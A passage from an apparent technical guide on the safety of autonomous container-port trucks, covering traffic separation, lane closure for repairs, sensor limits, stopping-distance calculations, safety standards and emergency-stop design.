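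Radio tags on workers' vests could do a similar job without a gate, by slowing or stopping trucks near each tag. They would suit mixed traffic better, but the software would miss a worker whose tag had a flat battery, was blocked by a container or had been left in a locker. The software can reasonably close a zone when it detects a tag, but it should never classify a zone as empty just because it detects none.

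### A lorry in a reserved segment

An autonomous truck can reserve the junction at the end of a row, which keeps other autonomous trucks away but doesn't stop a visiting lorry from pulling out in front of it. The Port of Felixstowe relies on traffic rules to prevent this. Hauliers must give way to autonomous trucks at junctions and at the ends of rows, and must never overtake them. WorldCargo News (2024) reports that a large LED panel on each truck shows which way it is going and when it is about to turn.

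How a fleet management system can respond to a visiting lorry depends on whether it has the lorry's position. *System for transporting containers using automated and manually driven heavy goods vehicles* (Wieschemann, Aldejohann and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by the crane maker Konecranes, describes a system that tracks both kinds of vehicle. Every visiting driver would receive a tracking device at the entrance that shows a route and gives a warning if the lorry strays from it. The system can also block areas so that only one vehicle is inside at a time. The patent describes a design and doesn't show whether drivers who visit often would heed the warning.

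If the lorry has no tracking device, the map still shows the junction as clear, and the autonomous truck keeps going until its own sensors detect the lorry. Fixed sensors can warn the truck earlier. In Fraunhofer IVI's *SAFE20*, a German project that ran from 2020 to 2024, the partners set up an "automation zone" in a depot. The zone recorded safety information and passed it to vehicles in real time. At a port, a scanner at the end of a row could detect a lorry hidden from the truck behind a stack of containers.

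Once any sensor detects a lorry in a segment reserved for an autonomous truck, the fleet management system should mark the segment as occupied and keep other trucks out until both vehicles have left. It shouldn't cancel the reservation and give the segment to another truck, because the first truck may already be in it.

Felixstowe also lets hauliers pull into a row ahead of an autonomous truck if they stay 8 metres away, which the port describes as "one truck and trailer length". But a 40-foot container alone is more than 12 metres long, so a driver who follows that description will leave much more than 8 metres. The longer gap is the better rule unless the truck is barely moving, because a truck travelling at 20 mph covers 8 metres in 0.9 seconds.

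Drivers also can't give way at a junction they don't know exists. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between an autonomous haul truck and a water cart at an open-pit mine. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The water cart's driver, coming the other way, didn't know the truck's path. Ports can prevent this cheaply by painting every junction and turning loop on the ground before adding it to the live map.

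### Speed caps, cranes and bad weather

Muthakana and colleagues found that yards with autonomous vehicles generally limit all traffic to about 20 km/h. Some vehicles slow down further in rain or fog, near pedestrians or when reversing. Felixstowe's limit is higher, at 20 mph (32 km/h). At that speed a truck has about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it has at 20 km/h and needs more room to stop.

A lower speed cap in rows where people often work would add little travel time over such short distances. It should apply to hauliers too, since a large difference in speed tempts drivers to overtake. Caps fail when the map assigns the wrong limit to a zone, or when a limit chosen for dry concrete stays in force on wet concrete. They also have no effect on a haulier who ignores the signs.

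Loading requires a different safeguard. If a truck drives off while a crane is still attached to its container, it can drag the load or damage the crane. A crane that lifts a container still locked to its trailer can lift the trailer too. At present, the truck driver watches the handover and reports anything irregular to the crane operator, according to Brenner, Lauber and colleagues in *Autonomous Driving of Commercial Vehicles within Cordoned Off Terminals*. If the truck has no driver, sensors or terminal staff must take over that job.

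Brenner and colleagues suggest that a driverless truck could use its hazard lights to show the crane operator that it is ready. This would be a useful signal, but it wouldn't stop the truck from moving. An interlock prevents the crane from lowering a container until the truck is stationary in the right place, and prevents the truck from leaving until the crane has released the container and risen clear. If a message is lost, both machines should stay where they are. A false "clear" is more dangerous, for example when one corner of the container is still attached, so the interlock should check all four corners.

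In bad weather, even a correct reservation may not keep vehicles apart. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, a loaded autonomous truck travelling at 27 km/h and an empty one travelling at 14 km/h collided in heavy rain. Nobody was nearby. A company spokesperson told Mining Technology that the wet road had caused one truck to slide into the other. The state's code of practice for autonomous mining contained only a general statement about suspending work "during adverse weather".

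A port needs someone with the authority to enforce the weather limits in the trucks' operational design domain, even though port concrete grips better than a mine road. Closure works best in stages. The port first lowers the speed cap and lengthens the gaps between trucks, then stops issuing jobs and sends the trucks to park. If it waits until the trucks can no longer drive safely, they will stop wherever they are, perhaps across a route that an ambulance needs.

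### Reaching a broken-down truck

When a truck breaks down between two stacks, a mechanic has to walk into an active lane, where nearby trucks can be dangerous even when stationary. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss at a mine, where two autonomous haul trucks stopped after a failed communications trailer reduced network coverage. Two operators went to recover them manually. As they tried to board, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

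Guy and colleagues advise sites to isolate the repair area temporarily, mark it clearly and tell everyone affected. They also say that no automated activity should start without the maintenance worker's awareness and agreement. In a port with mixed traffic, the following order would achieve this:

1. The mechanic waits outside the lane while the supervisor confirms the broken-down truck's number and location, using both the map and a camera.
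2. The supervisor closes the lane in the fleet management system, including a buffer at each end. Trucks on their way there get new routes. Those already inside drive out or stop, and the supervisor cancels their jobs so that they can't set off again when a signal returns.
3. Once the autonomous trucks have left or stopped, staff put barriers across both ends, because the software closure has no effect on visiting lorries.
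4. The supervisor checks the position of every truck assigned to the lane. A second person checks the lane itself from outside the barriers, looking for hauliers and anyone on foot.
5. The supervisor issues a permit to work and locks the closure so that it survives a software restart. Only the mechanic can release the lock.
6. The mechanic enters, isolates the truck's power and starts work. If the repair will take long, it is usually safer to tow the truck to a workshop.
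7. When the job is finished, the mechanic checks that everyone is out, takes away the tools and releases the lock. Staff remove the barriers, and the supervisor then reopens the lane. The repaired truck stays out of service until a competent person has inspected and tested it.

The second check in step 4 matters even when the map shows an empty lane. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors in a light vehicle who saw an empty haul truck leave a single-lane controlled area, assumed they could enter, and did so without following the entry procedure. On their way out, they collided with a second, loaded truck travelling at about 20 km/h. The report doesn't describe the haul trucks as driverless, but the mistake would be just as easy to make with driverless ones.

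### How much separation is practical

Guy and colleagues advise sites to minimise contact between automated vehicles and people "wherever possible", using separate routes, barriers and controlled access. If nobody is in the area, a missed detection can't injure anyone. They recommend a dedicated crossing point if human-driven vehicles must cross an automated area. But they accept that complete separation isn't always achievable, and their code sets no minimum performance requirements.

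Brenner and colleagues describe centrally controlled AGVs that can't detect obstacles at all, so the vehicles themselves would offer no protection to anyone who got through the fence that keeps people out. A port that separates people from trucks should therefore still buy trucks that can detect people.

The usual objection from existing ports is that their layout makes full separation impractical. Muthakana and colleagues agree that it requires considerable replanning, and add that many sites convert gradually to avoid shutting down, although this costs more per square metre. Transport & Logistics ME's *When you Consider Automation, Keep it Simple*, by consultants who help terminals plan automation, argues instead that almost any existing terminal could separate the two kinds of traffic. Hauliers would stop at the edge of the yard, where a low transfer crane would move containers between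 their lorries and the autonomous trucks.

For a terminal handling a million TEU a year, all of it imports and exports, the consultants estimate that separation would take 50 extra autonomous trucks and 12 transfer cranes, costing €33 million. Over 20 years, that is €1.65 per TEU before interest. They expect the terminal to recover some of this because the trucks would need fewer sensors and the quay cranes would make 27 moves an hour, rather than the 23 they assume for mixed traffic. The €33 million covers only trucks and cranes, and a port would also have to find land for the transfer area. The price of the equipment alone is a weak argument against separation, but a crowded port could have good reason to reject it for lack of space.

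In the Konecranes patent's compromise, visiting lorries and autonomous trucks use alternate aisles between the stacks, so they meet only at certain crossings and on the outer roads, where raised guides prevent wrong turns. This layout requires cranes that can serve a roadway on each side of a stack, but Felixstowe's newer yard cranes span only one roadway.

The patent's other main measure, keeping visiting lorries off the quay, needs no new yard cranes. Hauliers collect and deliver containers at the stacks, so they have no work beneath the ship cranes. An existing port could start with this measure, move as many jobs as possible out of the autonomous trucks' path, and close individual rows to those trucks while people work in them. Mixed traffic would then remain only in the rows and crossings where the layout leaves no alternative, and the port could concentrate its fixed sensors and lowest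 speed caps there.

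## Detecting people and stopping in time

Where a port can't keep people out of the way, an autonomous truck has to detect them and stop before it reaches them. Its sensors scan the ground ahead, software identifies what is there and which way it is moving, a controller decides whether to brake, and the brakes stop the truck. The truck keeps moving during all of these steps, so from 25 km/h it can easily travel 13 metres before it stops, more than the length of a 40-foot container.

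### From sensor to brakes

Laser scanners, also called lidar, measure distance by timing how long pulses of light take to bounce back. They work in the dark and are accurate to within a few centimetres, but they produce only a cloud of points. Cameras provide enough detail to tell a stevedore from a bollard, as long as there is enough light and the lens is clean. Radar directly measures how fast an object is approaching, and fog barely affects it, but its picture is coarse and steel containers fill it with reflections.

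Port trucks usually carry a mixture of sensors. The newer trucks at Felixstowe have all-round stereo cameras and a 128-line lidar, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UK's largest container port adopts self-driving trucks from Changning* (2025). In March 2026 the British company Oxa demonstrated a converted terminal tractor among ordinary traffic at the Port of Tyne. The tractor has two lidars on its front corners, five radars around its sides and cameras on tall mounts, according to Jackson's *Oxa at the Port of Tyne*. Another lidar and camera face backwards to measure the trailer's angle, so that the software can allow for it on turns.

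The software groups the points and pixels into objects and classifies each one as a person, a vehicle or something else. Oxa had to train its software further for the port, where it would meet machines such as reach stackers, the huge forklifts that handle containers. Tracking then links an object's positions from one scan to the next to estimate its speed and direction. A walking person moves about 16 cm between sweeps of a scanner that turns ten times a second, so a reliable estimate takes several sweeps. *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), advises limiting the speed of any vehicle that can't work out where obstacles are heading, so that it can always stop in time.

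Heavy trucks commonly use compressed air to apply their brakes, and the pressure takes a few tenths of a second to build up. Detection also takes time. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), written for systems that warn the drivers of construction and farm machines, allows up to 0.3 seconds for it. If a port truck took that long, a half-second total delay would leave only 0.2 seconds for the decision and the brakes.

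### Simple detection and learned detection

The simplest way to protect people is to have a scanner monitor a protective field, a zone ahead of the truck in which any object causes a stop. The scanner doesn't have to identify the object. An engineer can place a test piece of known size in the field, check that the truck stops, and expect the same result each time the test is repeated.

A scanner's protective field can't distinguish a person from a container beside a tight turn, so the truck may stop for both. The field also has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, but safety-rated outdoor scanners tend to have short fields. With a 4-metre field, half a second of delay and moderate braking, a truck could travel at no more than about 12 km/h.

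Learned perception uses a neural network trained on many labelled images or lidar scans. It can pick out a mechanic 40 metres away and recognise the steel wall behind as a container, so the truck can slow down well before anyone is in danger. But nobody can list in advance all the cases it will get wrong. For example, a lasher bent double under a steel rod may look unlike anything in the training data.

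Designers therefore combine a learned system, which drives the truck and slows it early, with a simpler channel that can stop it regardless of the network's output. DGUV recommends conventional methods wherever they are available and wants the vehicle to check an AI system's decisions, for example against a redundant channel. Outrider, an American maker of driverless yard tractors, added a separate safety system because even advanced AI can fail unexpectedly, according to FreightWaves' *Outrider builds industry-first safety system for driverless yard operations*. The safety system has 14 mechanisms, including redundant hazard detection.

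This protection depends on the simple channel staying independent. To reduce needless stops, a supplier might let the network shrink the protective field whenever it classifies the area as clear of people with high confidence. A single network error would then defeat both channels. A truck sometimes has to approach an object closely, as when it parks beside a loading platform, and the usual solution is to slow it to a crawl. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reproduces a rule that limits a truck to 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace, while its person detection is muted.

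### The stopping distance

The distance a truck needs to stop has two parts:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay in seconds between a person coming into view and the brakes taking effect, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the truck covers before it starts to slow, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

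A truck travelling at 25 km/h (6.94 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s², would need 13.1 metres to stop. It would travel 3.5 metres before the brakes took effect and another 9.6 metres while slowing. These values are illustrative. A real protective field would need an added margin for measurement errors and worn brakes.

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With the same delay and brakes, a truck needs 9 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 18 metres from 30 km/h, the maximum Hutchison Ports sets at Laem Chabang. It needs 20.5 metres from Felixstowe's limit of 20 mph (32 km/h).

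The same braking force slows a heavier truck less. Ross James, Oxa's director of solutions, told Jackson that a tractor's load can go from nothing to 40 tonnes in an instant. Suppose a tractor and empty trailer weigh 15 tonnes, and the controller applies just enough force to slow them at 2.5 m/s². If a crane adds a 30-tonne container and the controller doesn't adjust, the deceleration falls to 0.83 m/s² and the truck needs 32 metres to stop from 25 km/h. The truck should measure its load, and assume the heaviest load if the measurement fails.

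On slippery ground, grip limits how hard a truck can brake. Ordinary wet concrete usually allows more than 2.5 m/s², but a wet, oily patch may not, and the table assumes 1.5 m/s². On good ground, harder braking shortens the stopping distance, provided the container stays in place. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks requires the load to stay within its permitted position even during a protective stop, according to ANSI's summary, *ISO 3691-4:2023*.

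| Illustrative case | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 25 km/h (m) | Highest speed at the blind corner described below (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 2.5 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Harder braking | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Wet, oily ground | 0.5 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| Slow detection | 1.0 | 2.5 | 16.6 | 2.3 |
| Wet, oily ground and slow detection | 1.0 | 1.5 | 23.0 | 1.4 |
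| Brakes not adjusted for a 30-tonne container | 0.5 | 0.83 | 32.4 | 2.3 |

### Someone steps out from behind a stack

A 13-metre protective field does not help if a person enters it from the side, just in front of the truck. Suppose a checker walks out from behind a stack of containers 2 metres from the truck's path. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.6 m/s, the checker reaches the path in 1.25 seconds.

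The truck's brakes take effect after 0.5 seconds, which leaves 0.75 seconds to stop. Braking at 2.5 m/s², the truck can stop in that time only if it was going no faster than 1.9 m/s, or about 7 km/h, so this is the highest speed at which it will be stationary when the checker reaches its path. In general, the highest safe speed is a × (T − t), where a is the braking deceleration, T is the time the person takes to reach the path, and t is the delay before the brakes take effect.

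A truck at 25 km/h would stop in time if it were more than 13 metres away when the checker appeared. If it were 8 metres away, it would still be travelling at about 18 km/h when it and the checker reached the same point. If it were closer still, its front would pass first, and the checker could walk into the side of the trailer. A truck that can stop within 1.25 seconds avoids both collisions, wherever it is when the checker appears.

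Better sensors on the truck would help little, because the steel blocks their view until the checker steps out. Even if the delay fell to 0.3 seconds, the limit would rise only to about 8.6 km/h. Extra space would help far more. If barriers or the position of the lane meant that people first came into view 4 metres from the truck's path, the checker would take 2.5 seconds to reach it, and the truck could safely travel at 18 km/h. A fixed scanner at the end of the row would have a similar effect if it detected the checker that much earlier and the warning reached the truck without delay.

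Where a port has neither the space nor a fixed scanner, trucks should slow to walking pace at the corners. Driving 20 metres at 7 km/h instead of 25 km/h takes about 7 seconds longer, plus the time to slow down and speed up again. If a port wouldn't accept this delay at every row, it could slow trucks only at the rows that people on foot use and close the other rows to pedestrians.

### Performance levels

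Every calculation so far assumes that the sensor, the computer and the brakes work. ISO 13849, an international standard for machine safety, grades how reliably a safety function must work, from performance level a (the lowest) to e (the highest). The performance level applies to a complete function, such as "stop when something enters the protective field", from the sensor to the controls that apply the brakes.

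*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the factors that determine a level. Engineers consider whether the system has one channel or two, how long the components run before a dangerous failure, and what share of faults the self-tests detect. They also check that a single cause, such as water in a connector, can't disable both channels. Together these give a probability of dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in a million for level d.

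A failure rate that seems negligible for one truck is high enough to plan for in a large fleet. A hundred trucks each running 6,000 hours a year would total 600,000 hours, so a function at the weakest end of level d could fail dangerously about 0.6 times a year across the fleet. Such a failure hurts someone only if a person is in the way before a self-test or a mechanic finds the fault.

A performance level also gives little indication of what a working sensor can detect. A scanner may work exactly as its maker intended and still miss a person lying below its beam, so a supplier can't answer a question about crouching workers by quoting "performance level d". Engineers treat these detection limits as a separate problem, called the safety of the intended functionality, and a port should ask for evidence on this as well as on the performance level.

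### Whether ISO 3691-4 covers port trucks

ISO 3691-4 is the main international standard for driverless industrial trucks, including warehouse robots and AGVs. According to TÜV Rheinland, it requires performance level d for both person detection and brake control. The truck must stop before any rigid part of it or its load touches a stationary person. An older European standard required only a signal that enabled the truck to stop, whereas under ISO 3691-4 the manufacturer must assess the sensor and the brakes together.

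ANSI also requires brakes that can stop the truck within the range of its person detection, allowing for speed, friction, gradient and load. The brakes must apply automatically if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. A truck that exceeds its rated speed must stop, because its protective field may then be too short.

The standard only partly covers port trucks. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), defines a driverless industrial truck as a powered truck "designed to operate automatically to transport loads", which describes a port AGV well. But it contains no safety requirements for towed trailers, including the one that carries the container behind a terminal tractor. It also doesn't cover remotely controlled trucks, public roads, or the extra hazards of severe conditions such as extreme climates.

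The standard also excludes trucks intended for public zones, meaning places open to people "without specific training, instruction or awareness". There is a good argument that a terminal with a controlled gate is not a public zone if every visiting haulier has had instruction. The argument is much weaker if hauliers can drive in without instruction.

TÜV Rheinland notes that the scope of the 2020 edition excluded people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. ISO does not list that exclusion in the scope of the 2023 edition, but a truck that passes a test with a stationary person can still hit a moving one, such as the checker at the blind corner.

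DGUV classes harbour loading areas as restricted areas with limited access and treats ISO 3691-4's basic rules for object detection as a minimum there, whatever the vehicle's design. The operator assesses the risks the standard doesn't cover, including crossing traffic and overtaking. The speed limit for each area must be low enough for the vehicle to stop without a collision under foreseeable conditions. This guidance is sensible, and although it isn't law, a port would need a good reason to depart from it.

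Some suppliers have started to obtain certificates. AUMOVIO Engineering Solutions' *Radar perception for a better future in autonomous terminal logistics* states that Fernride, a German developer that uses AUMOVIO's radar work, was the first to achieve TÜV certification for autonomous terminal trucks. TÜV SÜD, the certifier, said only that it had assessed Fernride's safety and cybersecurity concept as an intermediate step, with driverless trials and the full conformity assessment still to come. Another developer, Embotech, says it has gone further and received an EC-type examination certificate for driverless tractors at gated sites, including ports, according to EVMagz. A buyer should check whether a certificate covers a concept or a finished truck, and under what conditions it applies.

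### People on the ground, fog and salt

People are easiest to detect when they are upright, visible and in dry daylight. DGUV lists the body sizes a vehicle should be designed for, based on the measurements of small adult women: 24.5 by 153.5 cm standing, 24.5 by 81 cm sitting and 24.5 by 39.5 cm lying down. If a 128-line lidar spreads its lines evenly over 40 degrees vertically, they are about 11 cm apart at 20.5 metres, the stopping distance from 20 mph. Around 13 lines would hit the standing person, but only two or three would hit the person lying down, and a kerb or a dropped twistlock might produce a similar pattern.

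Every sensor on the truck may miss a person under a trailer. DGUV says a stationary vehicle must not move off while there is an obstacle in its intended driving area, but a forward-facing scanner can't detect a mechanic lying between the trailer's rear wheels. Rear and side sensors cover part of the area the scanner misses, but the mechanic still needs to isolate the truck's power before going under the trailer.

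Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, the strength of the returning light falls in proportion to exp(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α depends on how thick the fog is. When visibility is 50 metres, α is about 0.06 per metre. The return from a person 13 metres away is about 21% as strong as in clear air, and at 20.5 metres it is about 9% as strong.

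Fog also reflects some of the light straight back, so the scanner can report a false object close to the truck. Fog can therefore cause both missed people and needless stops. *Fog-FWL* (2026) recorded vehicles in artificial fog and found that the usual method of picking out peaks in the returning light discards most of the returns from objects when the fog is dense. Better processing may recover some of them, but the paper's benchmark results are still to come.

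The effect of rain is harder to determine. Drops scatter the light, and water on the ground changes the light that is reflected back. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) used 24 daytime rain scenes from a public driving dataset. The dataset's labels did not record how hard it was raining or separate falling rain from a wet road. A supplier who has tested "in rain" on data like that can't tell a port how heavy the rain must be before its trucks should stop.

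Salt spray dries into a film on lenses and scanner windows. Safety-rated scanners can generally monitor their own windows and stop the truck when the film gets too thick, but a camera may send a slightly greyer picture to a network that is then less likely to recognise people. A port can check for this by placing a fixed target at the exit of the charging area and taking out of service any truck that no longer detects it at the proper distance. The same check would reveal a sensor knocked out of alignment.

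Low sun over the water can blind a camera, but a lidar facing the same way is usually less affected. A wet steel container wall can reflect a laser pulse or radar wave towards something else, making a person appear to stand where there is nobody. AUMOVIO Engineering Solutions collected radar data at a terminal in Tallinn to tune Fernride's system for these conditions, but its account gives no detection rates.

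Mixing sensor types helps because fog, glare and dirt rarely affect all of them equally. It doesn't help when people are behind a solid stack of steel, which hides them from lidar, cameras and most radar. DGUV asks for at least two reliable pieces of information before a vehicle makes a decision. If vehicles can't detect fog or slippery ground themselves, DGUV also wants someone to warn them or take other measures, such as lowering speeds or shutting down operations.

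### Missed people and needless stops

A learned detector gives each object a score for how likely it is to be a person, and its designers choose the score at which the truck reacts. Raising that threshold makes the truck stop less often for plastic sheeting, steam and puddles, but also makes it miss more people. No setting removes both errors, although better sensors and training can reduce both at once.

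Waiting for a second report before stopping the truck can prevent most needless stops. Suppose a detector examines ten scans a second and wrongly reports a person in one scan out of a thousand. If the truck stopped at every report, it would stop needlessly every 100 seconds on average, which no port would accept. If it stopped only after two reports in a row, and the errors were independent, it would stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. Waiting for the second report would delay braking by a tenth of a second, during which a truck moving at 25 km/h travels 0.7 metres.

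In practice, errors in successive scans are not independent. A plastic sheet that resembles a person in one scan will probably resemble one in the next, so waiting for another scan removes fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests. Misses can also repeat. A worker crouching behind a wheel may be hard to recognise for several seconds, and a detector that must recognise a person in two consecutive scans may not do so until the truck is very close.

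The lowest threshold for stopping is not always the safest, because needless stops create dangers of their own. A truck that brakes hard for no reason can cause a lorry to run into the back of it, and it may stop under a crane or across an emergency route. When false alarms are frequent, supervisors also learn to approve restarts without looking properly. And a port losing money on stoppages will press its supplier to make the trucks less sensitive. Fernride's *Keeping Your Terminal Safe While Automating Operations* describes a truck that, when the way ahead is unclear, adjusts its route or "stops only when necessary". That is a reasonable aim, but whether it is safe depends on who decides what is necessary and on what evidence.

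Graduated responses ease the conflict. The truck can slow down for a doubtful object 30 metres ahead, losing a few seconds if the object turns out to be a plastic sheet. At 10 km/h it needs only about 3 metres to stop, so its sensors have time to examine the object more closely. The truck can then stop for anything inside the protective field near it, without scoring the object first. Designers should accept less smooth driving rather than reduce that field.

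Port operators can test for needless stops and missed obstacles together. Aurrigo, a British company, had to show at an airport that its driverless baggage tractor would make no "ghost" stops but would react when testers put a box and a person in its path. The customer required this in 15 mm of rain, according to Megaproject, and the company says it has since run live trials in rain of 50 mm an hour. Aurrigo doesn't say how many runs it made, but the test design is right because a tractor would fail by either stopping constantly or never stopping.

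### Measured results

The best recent braking measurements come from cars. *Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two passenger cars in March 2026 at a proving ground in the Netherlands. A driver approached a stationary dummy car and steered away if the automatic emergency braking had not acted by the last safe moment. Under standard conditions, the braking system stopped the car on every run below 40 km/h, which covers all the port speeds discussed here.

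The system did less well at higher speeds. In 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, it stopped the car 16 times and the driver had to intervene in the other four. Some failures in the test programme happened within the limits of the UN regulation that governs these systems. In a smaller comparison, the approach speed varied about six times as much in five failed runs as in seven successful ones, which may mean that unsteady driving disrupted the system. With so few runs, this explanation needs further testing.

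Cellina and colleagues also compared emergency braking with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Cruise control began slowing at widely varying distances and nearly always stopped the car, though somewhat less often from 80 km/h. Emergency braking came late and hard. These results support slowing port trucks early, but the dummy car used as a target is far larger than a kneeling stevedore, and neither test car was pulling a 30-tonne container.

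Tests of heavy vehicles are encouraging but less detailed. Euro NCAP's *Driving change* (2026) reports that five of seven new regional delivery trucks earned the top safety rating, and Euro NCAP's *Scania P-series* (2026) found that one truck's emergency braking performed well in tests with pedestrians. These are rigid road trucks, typically up to 18 tonnes, with a driver at the wheel. The tests show that a heavy vehicle can detect a pedestrian and brake in time under test conditions, so being heavy does not in itself excuse a port truck that can't.

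There is little published evidence from ports. Oxa's tractor covered 140 to 150 km at the Port of Tyne without incident, according to Jackson. At an average of 15 km/h, that would be about ten hours of driving, far too little to reveal a rare failure. Jackson doesn't report how often the tractor met people on foot or stopped unnecessarily.

DGUV Test's procedure for warning systems would be a useful starting point for a port's own trials. A person stands in at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet, and kneels in some of them. In at least ten more positions, a screen hides about a third of the person's body. The system must detect the person every time and must never identify a cylinder about the size of an oil drum as a person, even when the cylinder has a high-visibility vest on it.

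DGUV Test keeps the machine stationary and excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke, so a port would have to add moving trucks, loaded trailers and its own weather, and run many more trials. A detector that misses one person in fifty has about a 13% chance of getting through a hundred independent trials without a miss. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand, a port would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. That would be a lot of work for a person, but a motorised dummy can do it overnight in an empty row, in the rain if necessary, while the truck's log also records every needless stop.

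## Emergency stops and manual override

A truck makes a protective stop only for a danger it has detected. When it misses one, or stops somewhere it can't stay, a person has to step in. "Override" can then mean four different acts: pressing an emergency stop on the truck, stopping a zone or the whole fleet, switching a truck out of self-driving mode, and moving it by hand. A port needs to keep them apart, because nearly everyone who works on the quay should be able to stop a truck and very few people should be able to drive one away. A sound arrangement would look like this:

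| Act | Who may do it | Where the signal goes | What the truck does | How it returns to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on the truck | Any trained person nearby | From the button, through a safety circuit on the truck, to the drive and brakes | Brakes to a halt and stays there | Someone checks the truck and the ground around it and releases the button, then a separate command starts the truck |
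| Zone or fleet stop | The supervisor, or a worker at a fixed stop button | From the control room or button, by radio, to every truck in the zone | Brakes under control and waits | The supervisor finds the cause, confirms that the zone is clear and restarts the trucks one at a time |
| Switch out of self-driving mode | An authorised operator | From a locked selector or paired controller to the truck, which reports its new mode to the fleet management system | Stays still and ignores the driving software | The operator moves clear and hands the truck back, and the supervisor accepts it |
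| Move by hand | An authorised operator or a remote driver | From the controls to the steering, drive and brakes | Moves slowly, and only while the person works the controls | The operator parks it, and a competent person checks it before it drives itself again |

### The button on the truck

An emergency stop button on the side of a truck is useful when the truck is stationary or creeping, for example if it edges forward while a stevedore is still pulling out a twistlock. It helps little when the truck is moving fast, because the person in the truck's path is the least able to reach the button. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

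The truck needs emergency stop buttons on both sides of the tractor and at the rear of the trailer. If the only button were at the front, someone at the back of a 16-metre tractor and trailer would need 10 seconds to walk to it, and in that time a truck creeping at 0.3 m/s would move three metres. If the port swaps trailers, the truck shouldn't be able to drive until the new trailer's buttons are connected and working.

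Guy and colleagues advise sites to let staff who aren't monitoring the vehicles stop the system if they notice a failure that hasn't set off a warning. Felixstowe tells visiting hauliers not to approach or touch a driverless truck after an incident. Both rules make sense, because a dockworker can learn where the buttons are and which way the truck may move, while a haulier who visits twice a year is safer phoning from the cab. However, a call takes too long to save someone a truck is about to hit.

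ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode, without getting in the way of freeing trapped people. The button must be red on a yellow background and latch when pressed until a person at the button releases it. The stop function must reach at least performance level c, one step below the level that driverless industrial trucks need for detecting people.

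EU law is less clear. The Machinery Regulation has similar rules for emergency stops, but section 3.3.3 of Annex III excludes a machine's "travelling function" from them. This exclusion makes sense when a driver has a brake pedal, but it leaves unclear whether a driverless truck must have a button that stops its wheels. A port can resolve this by requiring compliance with ISO 13850 in its purchase contract.

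### Cutting the power or braking first

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the machine's moving parts. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and removes the power once the machine is stationary. A category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards, which suits a truck waiting in a queue for a crane. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks.

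A truck keeps rolling after its drive power is cut, so a category 0 stop must also apply the brakes. Air-braked vehicles usually have springs that clamp the brakes on when the air pressure drops, even if every onboard computer has failed. The springs can't adjust for the load or a wet surface, so they may lock the wheels. If the tractor's rear wheels lock, the trailer can push the tractor into a jackknife.

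A category 1 stop can keep the anti-lock brakes and the steering working until the truck has stopped, so it is usually better for a truck moving with a container on board. But it depends on electronics that may have caused the stop. The safety circuit therefore needs to check that the truck is slowing down, and apply the spring brakes if it isn't.

A simple timer would be too slow at detecting brake failure. Braking from 25 km/h at 2.5 m/s² takes about 2.8 seconds, so a designer might set the timer to four seconds. A truck whose brakes had not responded would travel 28 metres in that time. Checking the truck's speed half a second after the brakes should have taken effect would detect the fault within about 3.5 metres.

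### Why the stop bypasses the driving software

Hutchison Ports says its autonomous trucks rely on electronic signals instead of mechanical control, and presents their quick response as an advantage. But with electronic control, a computer that freezes or makes a mistake could prevent the emergency stop button from applying the brakes. If the button only sent a stop request to the driving software, it would not work when that software had frozen, which is one of the situations where people most need it.

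Emergency stops usually rely on a circuit that must stay live for the truck to move, so the truck stops if someone presses the button, a cable is cut or the power fails. *ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites. An industrial PC plans its routes and detects obstacles, while a separate controller handles emergency stops and other functions that need a fast response.

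A stop command must also override other commands from people. A stevedore may press the stop button just as a supervisor, who can't see the stevedore on camera, orders the truck to a safer spot. Under European Union rules, the selected operating mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. Each person sees only part of the scene, so one person's stop command should be enough to keep the truck still.

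Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the truck, because whoever releases it is standing within arm's reach of the wheels. Under the Regulation, releasing it only permits a restart. The person then walks clear, and someone with a view of the truck gives a separate start command. By then the fleet management system should have cancelled the truck's old job, or the truck may set off for a crane that is already serving another truck. Sounding a horn or flashing a light a few seconds before the truck moves would give anyone still nearby time to step away.

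Protective stops can follow a looser rule. The Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after stopping if this causes no danger, so a truck that has stopped for a pedestrian can drive on once the pedestrian has gone. Huemer and colleagues chose a stricter rule for their forklift, which stops for an obstacle and then waits until a person confirms that it may continue.

### Stopping a zone or the whole fleet

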